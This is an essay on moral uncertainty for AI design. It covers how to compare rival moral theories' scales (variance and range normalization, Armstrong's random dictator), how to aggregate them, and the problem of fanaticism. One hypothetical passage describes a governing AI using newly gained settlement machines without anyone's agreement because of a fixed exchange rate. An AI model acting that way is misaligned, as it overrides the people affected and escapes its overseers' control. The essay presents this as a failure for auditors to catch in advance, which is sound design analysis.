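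Sometimes the content that two theories share gives only a range for how their stakes compare. Tarsney imagines Simone, who is unsure between classical utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to people below a certain level of well-being. The double weight could come from an extra value, such as fairness, that makes helping the badly off matter more than utilitarians think. Or it could come from better-off people having a weaker claim on others, which makes helping them matter less. If the theory doesn't include an explanation, Simone can at least say that on that theory the interests of the badly off count for between one and two times their utilitarian value, which is enough to settle many of her choices.

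The shared principle needn't be about how much good an act does. For example, David believes in absolute prohibitions, which bind him whenever he is more than 50% sure they apply. He must decide whether to kill Thomas, who is about to kill ten people, perhaps through no fault of his own. If David is 60% sure that Thomas is innocent and independently 70% sure that killing an innocent threat is forbidden, he is only 42% sure that killing Thomas would break a prohibition. His rule therefore allows him to kill Thomas, and he can apply it without putting a number on how wrong killing is.

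Tarsney calls a group of theories with enough in common to be compared a comparability class, and concedes that these classes may be few and small. Utilitarianism and an absolutist theory may have no common measure. If so, an agent might weigh the theories within each class and then just guess which class is right.

MacAskill and colleagues object that even closely related theories can give inconsistent rates. Suppose an agent divides her credence among three theories. The first values pleasure and knowledge equally, unit for unit, and the second does the same for knowledge and beauty. The third values beauty and pleasure, but makes a unit of beauty worth two of pleasure. If each good has a constant value across theories, a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge, which equals a unit of beauty, which equals two units of pleasure. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring the agent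 to have some belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the comparisons he set out to justify. That is a serious objection to a philosophical explanation, but it is less serious for an AI designer, who has to write the assumptions down anyway and can check them for contradictions of this kind.

### Amplified theories and a universal scale

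Two theories can agree on every ranking and differ only in how much everything matters. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who thinks the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers. Suppose she counts family and friends for 2 and strangers for 1. She then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. She might decide that relationships add no value, so that everyone counts for 1, a view they call Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she might decide that she should regard everybody as family, so that everyone counts for 2, which they call kinship utilitarianism. Kinship utilitarianism is an amplified version of Benthamite utilitarianism because it ranks all the options and gambles in the same way but makes every difference between them larger.

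If Sophie were certain of utilitarianism, which version she held would never affect what she should do. But if she has a credence of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in a theory that disagrees with it, the kinship version counts twice as much against that theory as the Benthamite version does. Accounts based only on the pattern of a theory's scores can't allow for this difference, since the two versions have the same pattern and must get the same scale. Comparing theories by their content can allow for it, because the Benthamite version keeps Sophie's old view of strangers, while the kinship version keeps her old view of friends.

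A sceptic may answthat Sophie has only one theory and two stories about how she reached it. MacAskill and colleagues point out that on kinship utilitarianism a killer does two wrongs, reducing welfare and violating a relationship, while on the Benthamite version he does only one. But two wrongs are worse than one only if reducing welfare is equally wrong on both theories, and the sceptic rejects comparisons of that kind. Their argument from feelings is stronger. Someone who comes to think that letting people die is as bad as killing them may reasonably be horrified by her past, or may reasonably blame killers less than before. These reactions seem to fit different beliefs, even though the beliefs rank acts identically.

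To explain the difference, MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale, by analogy with mass. Some philosophers think that mass consists only in relations, such as one object being heavier than another. Others think that each object has its own mass and that the relations follow from it. A world exactly like ours but with everything twice as massive makes sense only on the second view. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that each option likewise has its own degree of choiceworthiness. An option can then be more or less choiceworthy if one theory is true than if another is, whatever the two theories have in common.

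Christian Tarsney objected that many moral theories aren't committed to any such property. In response, the book limits its account to a particular view of what morality is, and allows that theories that presuppose another view may not be comparable with the rest. This is a significant limitation, because an AI that is also unsure about metaethics would need a rate for comparing those theories with the rest.

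In any case, we can't learn the rate from the universal scale. Every multiple of utilitarianism becomes a separate theory, and MacAskill and colleagues advise spreading credence over the multiples by the usual methods of ethics, including intuitions about cases. For example, they find it implausible that a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times as much on prioritarianism as on utilitarianism. Under expected choiceworthiness, only the credence-weighted average of the multiples affects the choice. If an AI splits its credence in the consent theory between two versions, with 90% on one where a consent point is worth one total-welfare point and 10% on one where it is worth 100, the effective rate is 10.9, and the unlikely version contributes 10 of that.

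### Constructing the comparison

In *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Riedener (2019) proposes that comparisons between moral theories result from ideal deliberation about what an agent ought to do given her uncertainty, rather than from a scale that exists independently of uncertain agents. Norms for forming beliefs guide this deliberation. A theorem in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener, 2020) shows how such judgements can fix an exchange rate between theories. If each theory's ranking of gambles and the agent's overall ranking satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the overall ranking respects agreement among the theories, then the overall ranking has an essentially unique representation as a sum of the theories' values weighted by credence. This representation determines how the theories' values compare.

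Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that favours giving money to charity and 0.9 in a theory that favours keeping it. If she ought to give, the difference in value between the two acts must be at least nine times as large on the theory that favours giving. Enough judgements like this would narrow the exchange rate between the two theories' units of value to a single number.

MacAskill and colleagues think an earlier version of this idea, which they attribute to Jacob Ross, gets the explanation backwards. In their view, people judge that the agent should give because they already think a great deal is at stake if charity is a duty. A constructivist can reply that the deliberation has its own rules. Riedener discusses one called conservatism, roughly the rule that people should revise their beliefs as little as they need to. Conservatism would stop Sophie from deciding that strangers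 matter a million times more than she used to think. But if designers get an AI's exchange rate from judgements about what the AI should do, they can't use the rate to check those judgements.

In 2020 Jennifer Rose Carr proposed leaving moral theories out of the calculation. The agent instead divides her credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option is, whichever theory is true. If she has a credence of 0.3 that an option's value is 10 and 0.7 that it is 2, its expected value is 4.4. These numbers all measure the same quantity, so there seems to be no need to convert between different theories' scales.

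Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that the difficulty returns when the agent asks where her numbers came from. In one of his cases, a man is unsure whether to eat fish because he trusts both Peter Singer and W. D. Ross. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing one function, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. Even though he isn't thinking about their theories, he has no reason to believe that the two functions use the same unit.

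Carr's proposal works better for Inti, whose doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. On the view that animal suffering hardly matters, she rates eating the fish at 1 and going without at −1. On the view that it matters as much as human suffering, she still rates going without at −1, because she would be just as disappointed, but she rates eating the fish at −6. If she gives the two views equal credence, eating the fish averages −2.5 and going without averages −1, so she should leave the fish. Her numbers are comparable because she used the same unit for both views. An AI that takes its theories from surveys or from several philosophers is more like the man with the blog post and the manuscript.

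### The two-envelopes problem

In a well-known puzzle, one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and reason that the other holds either half or double your amount, with equal chances. Its expected value therefore seems to be 1.25 times yours, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering), Brian Tomasik finds the same problem in attempts to average how much different animals matter. Suppose an AI is evenly split between a view on which a chicken counts as much as a human and one on which it counts one hundredth as much.

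| Unit held fixed | Equal view: human, chicken | Unequal view: human, chicken | Average: human, chicken | Chicken as a share of a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 1, 1 | 1, 0.01 | 1, 0.505 | 0.505 |
| One chicken | 1, 1 | 100, 1 | 50.5, 1 | about 0.02 |

The choice of unit changes the answer about 25-fold. If the AI can spare either one human or ten chickens the same pain, it should help the chickens when it measures in human units (5.05 against 1) and the human when it measures in chicken units (50.5 against 10). Switching rows only multiplies the unequal view's numbers by 100, which makes no difference to anyone certain of that view. If the unequal view used 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the two averages would differ by a factor of about 2,500.

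On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik accepts ordinary averaging when the doubt is factual. Suppose that what matters is a certain kind of brain activity, that scientists have measured it in humans, and that two elephants together are equally likely to have half as much of it as one human or twice as much. The elephants' expected value is then 1.25 humans, and the averaging works because a human has the same value in both cases. When the doubt is moral, he recommends letting the views bargain over resources instead of averaging them.

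Some people who compare the welfare of different species reply that most of the doubt about chickens is factual. People know from experience how bad their own pain is, and they wonder how much of the same thing a chicken feels. If that is right, the human unit should be held fixed, and the answer is 0.505. Learning more about how brains produce pain wouldn't normally make a person's own toothache matter less to them.

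This is a good reply when the question is how much a chicken suffers, but it doesn't help someone who knows exactly what the chicken feels and wonders whether equal pain counts for less in a simpler mind. There is also more than one human unit. A person who is unsure whether her pain matters more than her thwarted plans can't treat the value of both as fixed. An intelligent alien could use its own pain as the unit and get a different average. The designers of an AI that follows this method need to say whose experience it should start from.

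The same problem arises when a designer spreads credence over amplified versions of a theory. The rate of 10.9 total-welfare points per consent point came from holding the total-welfare scale fixed. If the designer holds the consent scale fixed instead, a total-welfare point is worth one consent point with 90% credence and 0.01 with 10%, which averages 0.901. A consent point is then worth only about 1.1 total-welfare points, and the AI switches from slow expansion to rapid expansion.

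### What the designer has to write down

To compare theories by content, designers have to name something that connects them. The consent theory and the total-welfare theory have no value in common, so the governing AI would need a bridge like the one in Hudson's case. Suppose a total-welfare point stands for a million years of good life, and a consent point stands for respecting the agreement of five million people. Suppose also that the designers adopt a mixed theory on which respecting one person's agreement matters as much as two years of good life. A consent point is then worth ten total-welfare points, and the AI would choose slow expansion.

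The specification should include the two-year figure and the reasons for it, since that is the part citizens can understand and dispute. It should also state which quantity stays fixed when the AI averages, and which of the AI's doubts are factual. Where the designers can defend only a range, they should give the range. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* extends this idea to theories that only rank options, though it questions whether many such theories are credible. It would be absurd for a theory to rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but have no way to represent the bombing as much worse. With a very wide range, however, the AI may be able to rule out only those options that some alternative matches or beats at every possible rate.

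An auditor can find some mistakes with arithmetic. One check is to rewrite all the scores in another theory's units and run the decision again. If the choice changes, the AI has been averaging ratios, as in the chicken example. Another check is to multiply the conversion rates around a loop of three theories; the product should be exactly 1.

A rate can pass both checks and still be wrong, so the auditor also has to apply it to other decisions. At two years per person, a housing project that gave its residents a total of 1,000 extra years of good life would justify overriding up to 500 people who refused to move. If citizens find that outrageous, the rate is probably too low. A smaller error would be harder to catch because each decision could look reasonable by itself. It would show up only across many close cases, where the AI overrode refusals slightly too often.

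## Setting a common scale by statistical rules

Designers who can't defend an exchange rate such as two years of good life for one person's agreement can set one by normalization instead. They ignore what the theories value and measure only how far apart each theory's scores lie, then stretch or shrink the scores until every theory has the same spread. This requires only the scores, so a programmer can apply it even to theories that have no value in common.

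### Four rules

Each rule divides a theory's scores by a number *s* that measures their spread. For a theory *t* that scores *n* options, with a mean score of *m*, the main candidates are:

- range: *s* = max *t*(*a*) − min *t*(*a*), which puts the worst option at 0 and the best at 1 once the scores are shifted;
- best minus mean: *s* = max *t*(*a*) − *m*;
- variance: *s* = √(Σ(*t*(*a*) − *m*)² / *n*), the standard deviation, which gives every theory a variance of 1;
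- mean difference: *s* = ΣΣ|*t*(*a*) − *t*(*b*)| / *n*², the average gap between two options drawn at random.

The exchange rate between two theories is the ratio of their spreads. In the running example, the total-welfare scores have a range of 100 and the consent scores a range of 10, so one consent point is worth 10 total-welfare points. Adding the raw scores led the AI to choose rapid expansion. After range scaling, rapid expansion totals 0.4, slow expansion 0.7 and no expansion 0.6, so the AI chooses slow expansion. The standard deviations, about 41.9 and 4.19, also give a rate of 10 and the same choice.

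All four rules give 10 here because the total-welfare scores (100, 70, 0) are the consent scores (10, 7, 0) multiplied by ten and assigned to the policies in reverse order. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, points out that the known methods always agree when two theories mirror each other like this. Real theories rarely do, so a designer usually needs a reason to prefer one rule.

### Equal say

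In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) judge the rules by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does. They argue that natural-looking comparisons can violate it badly. If a designer makes total and average utilitarianism agree about the stakes in worlds with one person, as in Hedden's example, total utilitarianism determines almost every decision about population size, but if they are made to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism does.

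The rules differ in what they count as influence. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong explains them by what a follower of each theory would pay, in that theory's own units, to change who decides. Range scaling equalizes what followers would pay to take over from a nemesis who wants the worst possible result. Best minus mean equalizes what they would pay to take over from someone who chooses at random. Mean difference equalizes the average amount they would pay to move from the worse to the better of two randomly drawn options. Variance can't be explained this way because it depends on the squares of the gaps between options' values.

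One can also reject the goal. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss the reply that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if little is at stake in a decision according to a theory, the calculation should reflect that. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, makes a similar complaint about range scaling, which Lockhart proposed for moral theories in 2000.

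The strength of this complaint depends on the purpose of the scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord separate three purposes. A rule might describe how the theories' stakes truly compare, override the true comparison so that theories with enormous stakes don't dominate the decision, or supply a workable scale where no true comparison exists. The complaint is serious for a rule with the first purpose, but equal say is a sensible aim for the other two. The designers of the governing AI, who couldn't find a shared value to connect welfare and consent, would probably need a rule of the third kind.

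### The case for variance

Range scaling can give a theory far too much influence when it sorts options into just two groups. In one of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's cases, a woman could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range scaling makes the lie as bad as the whole drop from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, that drop is 20 billion, and 1% of it is 200 million, more than her family's lives are worth on the utilitarian scale. She must therefore tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%, because that fraction of the drop still equals 200 happy lives.

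Variance scaling does better here because most of her options score close together on the utilitarian scale, so the utilitarian scores have a small standard deviation compared with their range. The absolutist scores fall into two clumps, so their standard deviation is large compared with their range. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation makes the lie matter less relative to her family's lives.

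Scaling by best minus mean has a different fault, which is that it can give a theory much more weight than another with the reverse scores. Suppose there are ten options. One theory scores the first nine at 10 and the last at 0, while another scores the first nine at 0 and the last at 10. The best option is 1 above the mean on the theory with one terrible option, and 9 above it on the theory with one excellent option. After scaling, the theory with the terrible option counts nine times as much as the other.

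MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give two formal arguments. In one, they measure a theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference, since a theory that scores all options equally can't affect the choice. For a theory that scores two options 3 and 4, the nearest indifferent theory scores both 3.5, a straight-line distance of about 0.71. A theory that scores the options −4 and 1 is about 3.54 from its nearest indifferent theory, five times as far. With any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so equalizing the distances is the same as variance scaling.

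That result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance means the largest single gap, the same reasoning supports range scaling. If it means the sum of the gaps, it supports equalizing the average distance from the median option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure.

The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when nothing is known about how others will vote. Suppose the agent gains slightly more credence in some theory. The chance that this reverses its choice between two options is proportional to the gap in value that the theory assigns them, so equalizing this chance across theories leads to the mean-difference rule. But a follower of the theory should also care how much better the new choice is, which is the same gap. Multiplying the chance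 by the gain gives a quantity proportional to the square of the gap, and equalizing its average across theories leads to the variance rule.

Variance is the only rule that both arguments support, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively conclude that it is the best. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter of their book to the approach, which they call variance voting, and Ecoffet and Lehman have adapted it for trained agents. The voting argument is the more persuasive because it explains why the rule uses squares. However, it assumes ignorance about what the other theories favour, and the designers of an AI know which theories are on the list. A rule that gives a theory equal influence on average, across all the rivals it might have had, can still give it too much or too little influence against its actual rivals.

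### Duplicates, irrelevant details and lies

Armstrong worked on the same rules with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill but ranks the rules differently. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he calls range scaling the dumbest of them but reports that it has the best formal properties. He states several of the tests as axioms in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*.

| Test | Range | Best minus mean | Variance | Mean difference |
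|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale for a theory and its exact opposite | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate options make no difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Irrelevant observations make no difference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Removing an unchosen option never changes the choice | No | No | No | No |

Duplicates are easy to create by accident. If an official lists the no-expansion option twice, once as "stay" and once as "stay and publish a report", and both theories score the two versions the same, the best-minus-mean rate rises from 10 to about 17.7 total-welfare points per consent point. Slow expansion wins in the running example only when the rate is between about 2.9 and 15.6, so the AI chooses not to expand. Under variance scaling, the same duplication raises the rate only to about 10.7, and the choice stays the same. Range scaling isn't affected.

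The third test is about details that don't matter under any of the theories, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Armstrong applies the rules to an agent's policies, meaning complete plans for what to do after each possible observation. If the ink might turn out blue or black, the number of plans grows, because the agent can plan one response for blue and another for black. Many of the new plans are mixtures with middling expected scores, which reduces the spread. Suppose one theory's scores depend only on what the agent does about the proposal, and another theory's scores depend only on other choices. With equal chances of blue and black, the first theory's standard deviation falls by about 29% and the other's doesn't change, so variance scaling gives the first about 41% more weight than before. Armstrong considers this a big worry, because an agent would have to keep track of every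 irrelevant fact in the universe to get its moral scale right.

These failures do less damage if designers choose a weight for each option. They can split one option's weight between its two duplicates and give the ink-dependent plans almost none. But then somebody has to decide which options are really the same.

Under any of these rules, the people who supply a moral theory's scores can influence the result by lying. If advocates of the consent theory report slow expansion as 5 instead of 7, they get their favourite policy, no expansion, under both range and variance scaling. According to Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt showed that variance scaling resists such misreporting in some circumstances, provided that whoever reports the scores doesn't know which options score well under the other theories. Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, has warned strongly against relying on it. The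 protection requires voters to share the same beliefs about which outcomes are likely, which real voters don't, and Quinn thinks the strategic voting that variance scaling encourages in practice is particularly bad. The warning seems relevant to anyone who collects scores from advocates of rival moral theories, since they usually know each other's positions well.

### How unchosen options change the choice

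The last test in the table matters most for an AI. Suppose rapid expansion turns out to be physically impossible, leaving only slow expansion and no expansion. The total-welfare theory ranks slow expansion higher, and the consent theory ranks no expansion higher. With only two options, every rule gives both theories the same gap, so the theory with more credence decides the choice. No expansion wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The AI preferred slow expansion to no expansion when rapid expansion was possible, and it reverses that preference when rapid expansion is ruled out, even though it wasn't going to choose rapid expansion.

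Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose an official suggests a crash programme that would exhaust the society's resources and then fail. It scores −300 on the total-welfare theory and −10 on the consent theory, so both rank it last. Under range scaling, rapid expansion now totals 0.70, slow expansion 0.88 and no expansion 0.90, so the AI decides not to expand. Variance scaling leads to the same choice. The table shows how many total-welfare points a consent point is worth under each rule. Its last column shows the case where a new power, described below, is added instead of the crash programme.

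| Rule | Original three options | With the ruinous option | With the new power instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Best minus mean | 10 | 16.1 | 123 |
| Variance | 10 | 20.6 | 93.6 |
| Mean difference | 10 | 19.0 | 81.9 |

All the rates in the last two columns are above 15.6, so all four rules pick no expansion in both cases.

Anyone who can add to the list can therefore influence the decision without giving any argument about it. A commenter on Armstrong's statement of the axioms objects that, if impossible outcomes count, someone could rig the scale against a theory by adding outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to that theory but nearly neutral according to the other. The official with the crash programme does much the same by adding a possible outcome.

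Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects to range scaling because of this dependence on the available alternatives, and adds that the rule can lead to courses of action that are worse than others the agent could have taken. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove a related result for every rule that sets the scale separately in each decision. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that ranks C over B over A, 0.3 in one that ranks A over C over B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B over A over C. When it faces the options two at a time, it chooses B over A and C over B, each supported by 0.7 of its credence, but also A over C, supported by 0.6, so its choices form a cycle.

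Scaling each decision separately also discards information about which decisions matter. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) give the firefighting robot a different choice of two rooms. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.99 and scores of −1 for the left room and −2 for the right. Deontology has a credence of 0.01 and scores of −10,000 for the left and −1,000 for the right. Adding the raw scores, weighted by credence, sends the robot to the right. Any of the four rules, applied to just these two options, sends it to the left, because the gaps of 1 and 9,000 become equal and utilitarianism has the higher credence.

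Szabo and colleagues want this result, since they think a theory with so little credence shouldn't control the robot. But they say such differences can't simply be normalized away. In their example, the large numbers represent the force of an obligation, and they assume from the start that the theories share a scale. If that assumption is right, rescaling the scores removes real information about the obligation's force. Rescaling loses much less if the numbers came from an engineer's guess at how to represent a strong rule.

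### When the AI gains new powers

An AI's options can change overnight with a software update, much faster than people's do. Suppose the governing AI gets machines that could settle thousands of worlds without anybody's agreement, an option worth 1,000 on the total-welfare theory and 0 on the consent theory. Suppose also that the crash programme is no longer an option. Under range scaling, the new option totals 0.40, rapid expansion 0.04, slow expansion about 0.45 and no expansion 0.60. The AI had been expanding slowly, but now it stops, even though it doesn't use the new machines and has learned nothing about morality or the effects of slow expansion.

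In the units from the last section, changing the rate from 10 to 100 raises the value of one person's agreement from two years of good life to 20. If the AI used the same list to set the scale for its other decisions, it would also cancel housing projects and medical programmes it had approved the week before.

A different power would make the AI less cautious about overriding people. Suppose it learns how to manipulate the beliefs of the whole population, which would bring no gain in welfare and would score −100 on the consent theory. The range of the consent scores grows from 10 to 110, and a consent point is now worth about 0.9 total-welfare points. The AI then expands rapidly, and treats one person's agreement as worth about two months of good life. It would never choose the manipulation, which neither theory recommends, but merely having the option makes ordinary refusals count for less.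 Variance scaling gives almost the same rate, about 0.95 total-welfare points per consent point.

A defender of equal say could answer that the stakes really have changed. If a theory implies that more is at stake in the AI's decisions, the AI can give less weight to that theory's verdicts on small matters, much as a bargainer with a large claim might concede minor points. This makes some sense if the scale only divides influence among theories that can't otherwise be compared, but none if the rate should reflect how much consent matters, since that doesn't depend on what the AI's machines can do.

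### Attempts to fix the list

Before calculating the scale, designers could drop any option that another option matches or beats on every theory. This removes the crash programme and the mass manipulation. It doesn't remove the new settlement power, because the total-welfare theory ranks that option first. It would also keep a ruinous option that scored −300 on total welfare but 11 on consent, and that option would raise the range-scaling rate to about 36.

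Armstrong at first preferred best minus mean to the other rules because improving on a random choice is, in a sense, an agent's job. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he raises doubts about using a random choice as the baseline. It could mean random outputs, which would make actions that take fewer keystrokes to select more likely, or it could mean a random pick among outcomes. If one option leads to twenty later choices and another leads to none, it isn't clear whether to count two options or twenty-one. He thinks a more basic problem is that a random policy includes actions that aren't sensible under any theory.

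His replacement is a "random dictator", a policy that picks one theory at random, with chances equal to the credences, and follows the policy that theory ranks highest. Each theory's spread is then the gap between the value it assigns to its own best policy and the expected value it assigns to the random dictator. In the running example, the random dictator expands rapidly with probability 0.4 and doesn't expand with probability 0.6. Its expected value is 40 by the total-welfare theory, 60 short of that theory's best, and 6 by the consent theory, 4 short of its best. The rate is therefore 60/4, or 15, and slow expansion wins by 91 to 90 in total-welfare points. Adding the ruinous option changes nothing, because no theory ranks it highest, and adding duplicates changes nothing either.

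Armstrong himself points out a flaw in the method. A theory with high credence is often the dictator, so its gap is small, and dividing by a small gap increases its weight. The sum then multiplies that weight by the same credence. If two theories have directly opposed favourites and credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first outweighs the second by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The method also fails to protect against growing powers. With the new settlement option, the rate jumps from 15 to 150 and the AI stops expanding.

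MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend a more thorough remedy. The agent should use one scale based on all the decisions it might face, each weighted by its probability, instead of rescaling the theories for each decision. Because this fixes the exchange rate between theories, an unchosen option can no longer affect the choice, and the agent's choices no longer go in circles. Theories can also treat some decisions as more important than others, as they should if telling a lie is trivial to a utilitarian and grave to a Kantian.

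For the probabilities, they suggest the agent's "fundamental prior", meaning its beliefs before it has any evidence. If the agent used its current beliefs, the scale would change as it learned which decisions were coming. They admit that the method would be hard for people to apply, because few know where an option falls among all possible options, but say they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a procedure. Designers need a procedure, however, and an AI has no fundamental prior over options unless its designers write one or training happens to produce it.

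Small differences in that prior can decide the policy. Suppose the reference list contains the three original policies and the ruinous one, and the designers use variance scaling. If the ruinous option has a weight of 3% and the other three share the rest equally, the rate is about 15.0 and the AI expands slowly. If the weight is 4%, the rate is about 15.8 and the AI doesn't expand. It is hard to imagine how designers could use evidence to choose between those weights. Range scaling avoids this problem only by ignoring weights, so an option with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising counts fully once it is on the list. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post adds that no one can list every policy open to a real agent, and that an adversary could exploit the attempt. That favours variance scaling, because designers can at least estimate variance from a sample.

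A fixed scale also stops giving the theories equal say when the AI gains powers that weren't on the list. If the designers keep the original rate of 10 and the AI then gains the settlement power, the new option totals 400, against 70 for slow expansion and 60 for none. The AI uses the power without asking anyone. If the designers had foreseen the power and listed it, the rate would have been 100 from the start, and the AI would have refused even slow expansion for years before it could do anything more drastic. Listing every conceivable option doesn't work either, because the total-welfare theory has no best conceivable outcome and therefore no finite range.

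The same problem came up in the comments on Armstrong's 2019 post. Suppose an agent fixes its scale while unsure how big the universe is. If the universe turns out to be much bigger than expected, the agent will put almost all its effort into total utilitarianism, and if it turns out to be small, almost none. Armstrong tentatively suggested calculating a separate scale for each possible size. He noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and said he would think more about it.

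Of these options, a fixed rate seems the safest for a governing AI. It can still fail, but an auditor can see the failures in advance by including a proposed new power in the calculation before anyone switches it on. If the power would win by a huge margin under one theory and have no value under another, people can decide whether to permit it. When the AI recalculates its own scale, the effects of a new power are spread over thousands of unrelated decisions.

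The designers would still need to record the reference list, the weights and the resulting rate, and to compare that rate with judgements about real cases. Suppose the rule equates one person's agreement with 20 years of good life, but hardly anybody who looks at the housing project would put it above three years. The designers will probably decide the list was wrong and adjust it. They may well be right to, but they are then choosing the list to produce a rate they already believe in.

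## Choosing the rule that combines the theories

Suppose the designers of the governing AI have settled on credences of 0.4 in the total-welfare theory and 0.6 in the consent theory, and have used range scaling to put both theories on a common scale. Rapid, slow and no expansion then score 1, 0.7 and 0 on the total-welfare theory, and 0, 0.7 and 1 on the consent theory. The AI needs an aggregation rule to choose one policy from these numbers, and different rules lead to different policies.

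### Adding, ranking or picking a favourite

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness again chooses slow expansion, which scores 0.7, against 0.6 for no expansion and 0.4 for rapid expansion. The rule's main attraction is that it accounts for how much is at stake. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that favours relatives. Giving the money to a malaria charity scores 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the other, while giving it to relatives scores 10 and 60. The expected scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives, so the rule chooses the charity even though the more probable theory favours the relatives. People reason like this when they wear seat belts, since a crash is unlikely but would matter a great deal.

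Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, doubt that moral uncertainty is enough like ordinary risk to justify maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because rival theories may share no unit. They also think a morally uncertain person should look for a good compromise between theories instead of a good gamble. In one example, Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 0.4 in one that favours local soup kitchens. Each theory values a dollar for its preferred cause as much as five for the other. If Jane spends *d*% of her fortune on deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8*d*. This rises with *d*, so under the rule she should give the soup kitchens nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues would have her split the money 60–40. If returns diminish, Jane could also maximise expected choiceworthiness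 by splitting the money, but the split would be 60–40 only by coincidence.

My Favourite Theory follows the consent theory here, so the AI would not expand. The rule needs no common scale, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that many people live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. But the rule ignores the stakes. If slow expansion scored 0.999 on the consent theory instead of 0.7, the AI would still refuse to expand, giving up most of what the total-welfare theory values for almost no gain on the consent theory.

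The Borda count, a voting method, uses each theory's whole ranking. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The AI weights these scores by its credence in each theory and adds them up. No expansion gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, slow expansion gets 0, and rapid expansion gets −0.4, so the AI doesn't expand. Since the method needs only rankings, MacAskill and colleagues use it when theories rank options but provide no meaningful measure of how much better one is than another.

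But the number of options ranked between two policies is a poor measure of how much better one is than the other. Suppose an official proposes a tiny outpost, built without asking anyone. The total-welfare theory ranks it between slow expansion and no expansion, and the consent theory ranks it between slow and rapid expansion. Both theories rank the outpost below slow expansion, so the AI would never choose it. Yet adding it to the list changes the scores to 1 for slow expansion and 0.6 for no expansion, so the AI now expands slowly.

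### Fanaticism

Expected choiceworthiness has the opposite fault to My Favourite Theory, because a theory with very high stakes can determine the choice even when the credence in it is very low. Suppose the governing AI has a credence of 0.01 in a third theory, on which rapid expansion is enormously important, and lowers its other credences so that the total stays at 1. The two original theories together favour slow expansion by about 0.3 points, where 1 point is the whole range of the consent theory. The third theory reverses the result if it puts rapid expansion more than about 30 points above slow expansion. With a credence of one in a million, the gap has to be about 300,000 points. However low the credence, some finite gap is large enough to reverse the result.

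Szabo and colleagues define this formally. They call a group of theories dominant if the rule ranks the options exactly as it would using that group alone, and the remaining theories alone would give a different ranking. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options one starts with, one can add a dominant group whose total credence is at most *k*. The definition requires this to be possible for every starting point because it can sometimes be reasonable for a low-credence theory to decide a case. For example, if two theories with nearly equal credence disagree by equal amounts, a third theory with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably break the tie.

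A rule that is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and 0.5 is called "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God. Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. So is maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest. Maximin ignores credences, so any theory that gives an option a terrible score can determine the choice, but an equally extreme theory with only good scores has no effect.

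A theory can also dominate the others because of the number of people affected. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord study theories of how good it is to have more or fewer people. They think uncertainty about these theories is the only honest response. Many of the theories try to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. But they cite theorems showing that any theory that avoids this conclusion must accept something else that seems wrong, such as sometimes preferring to add people with bad lives over people with good ones.

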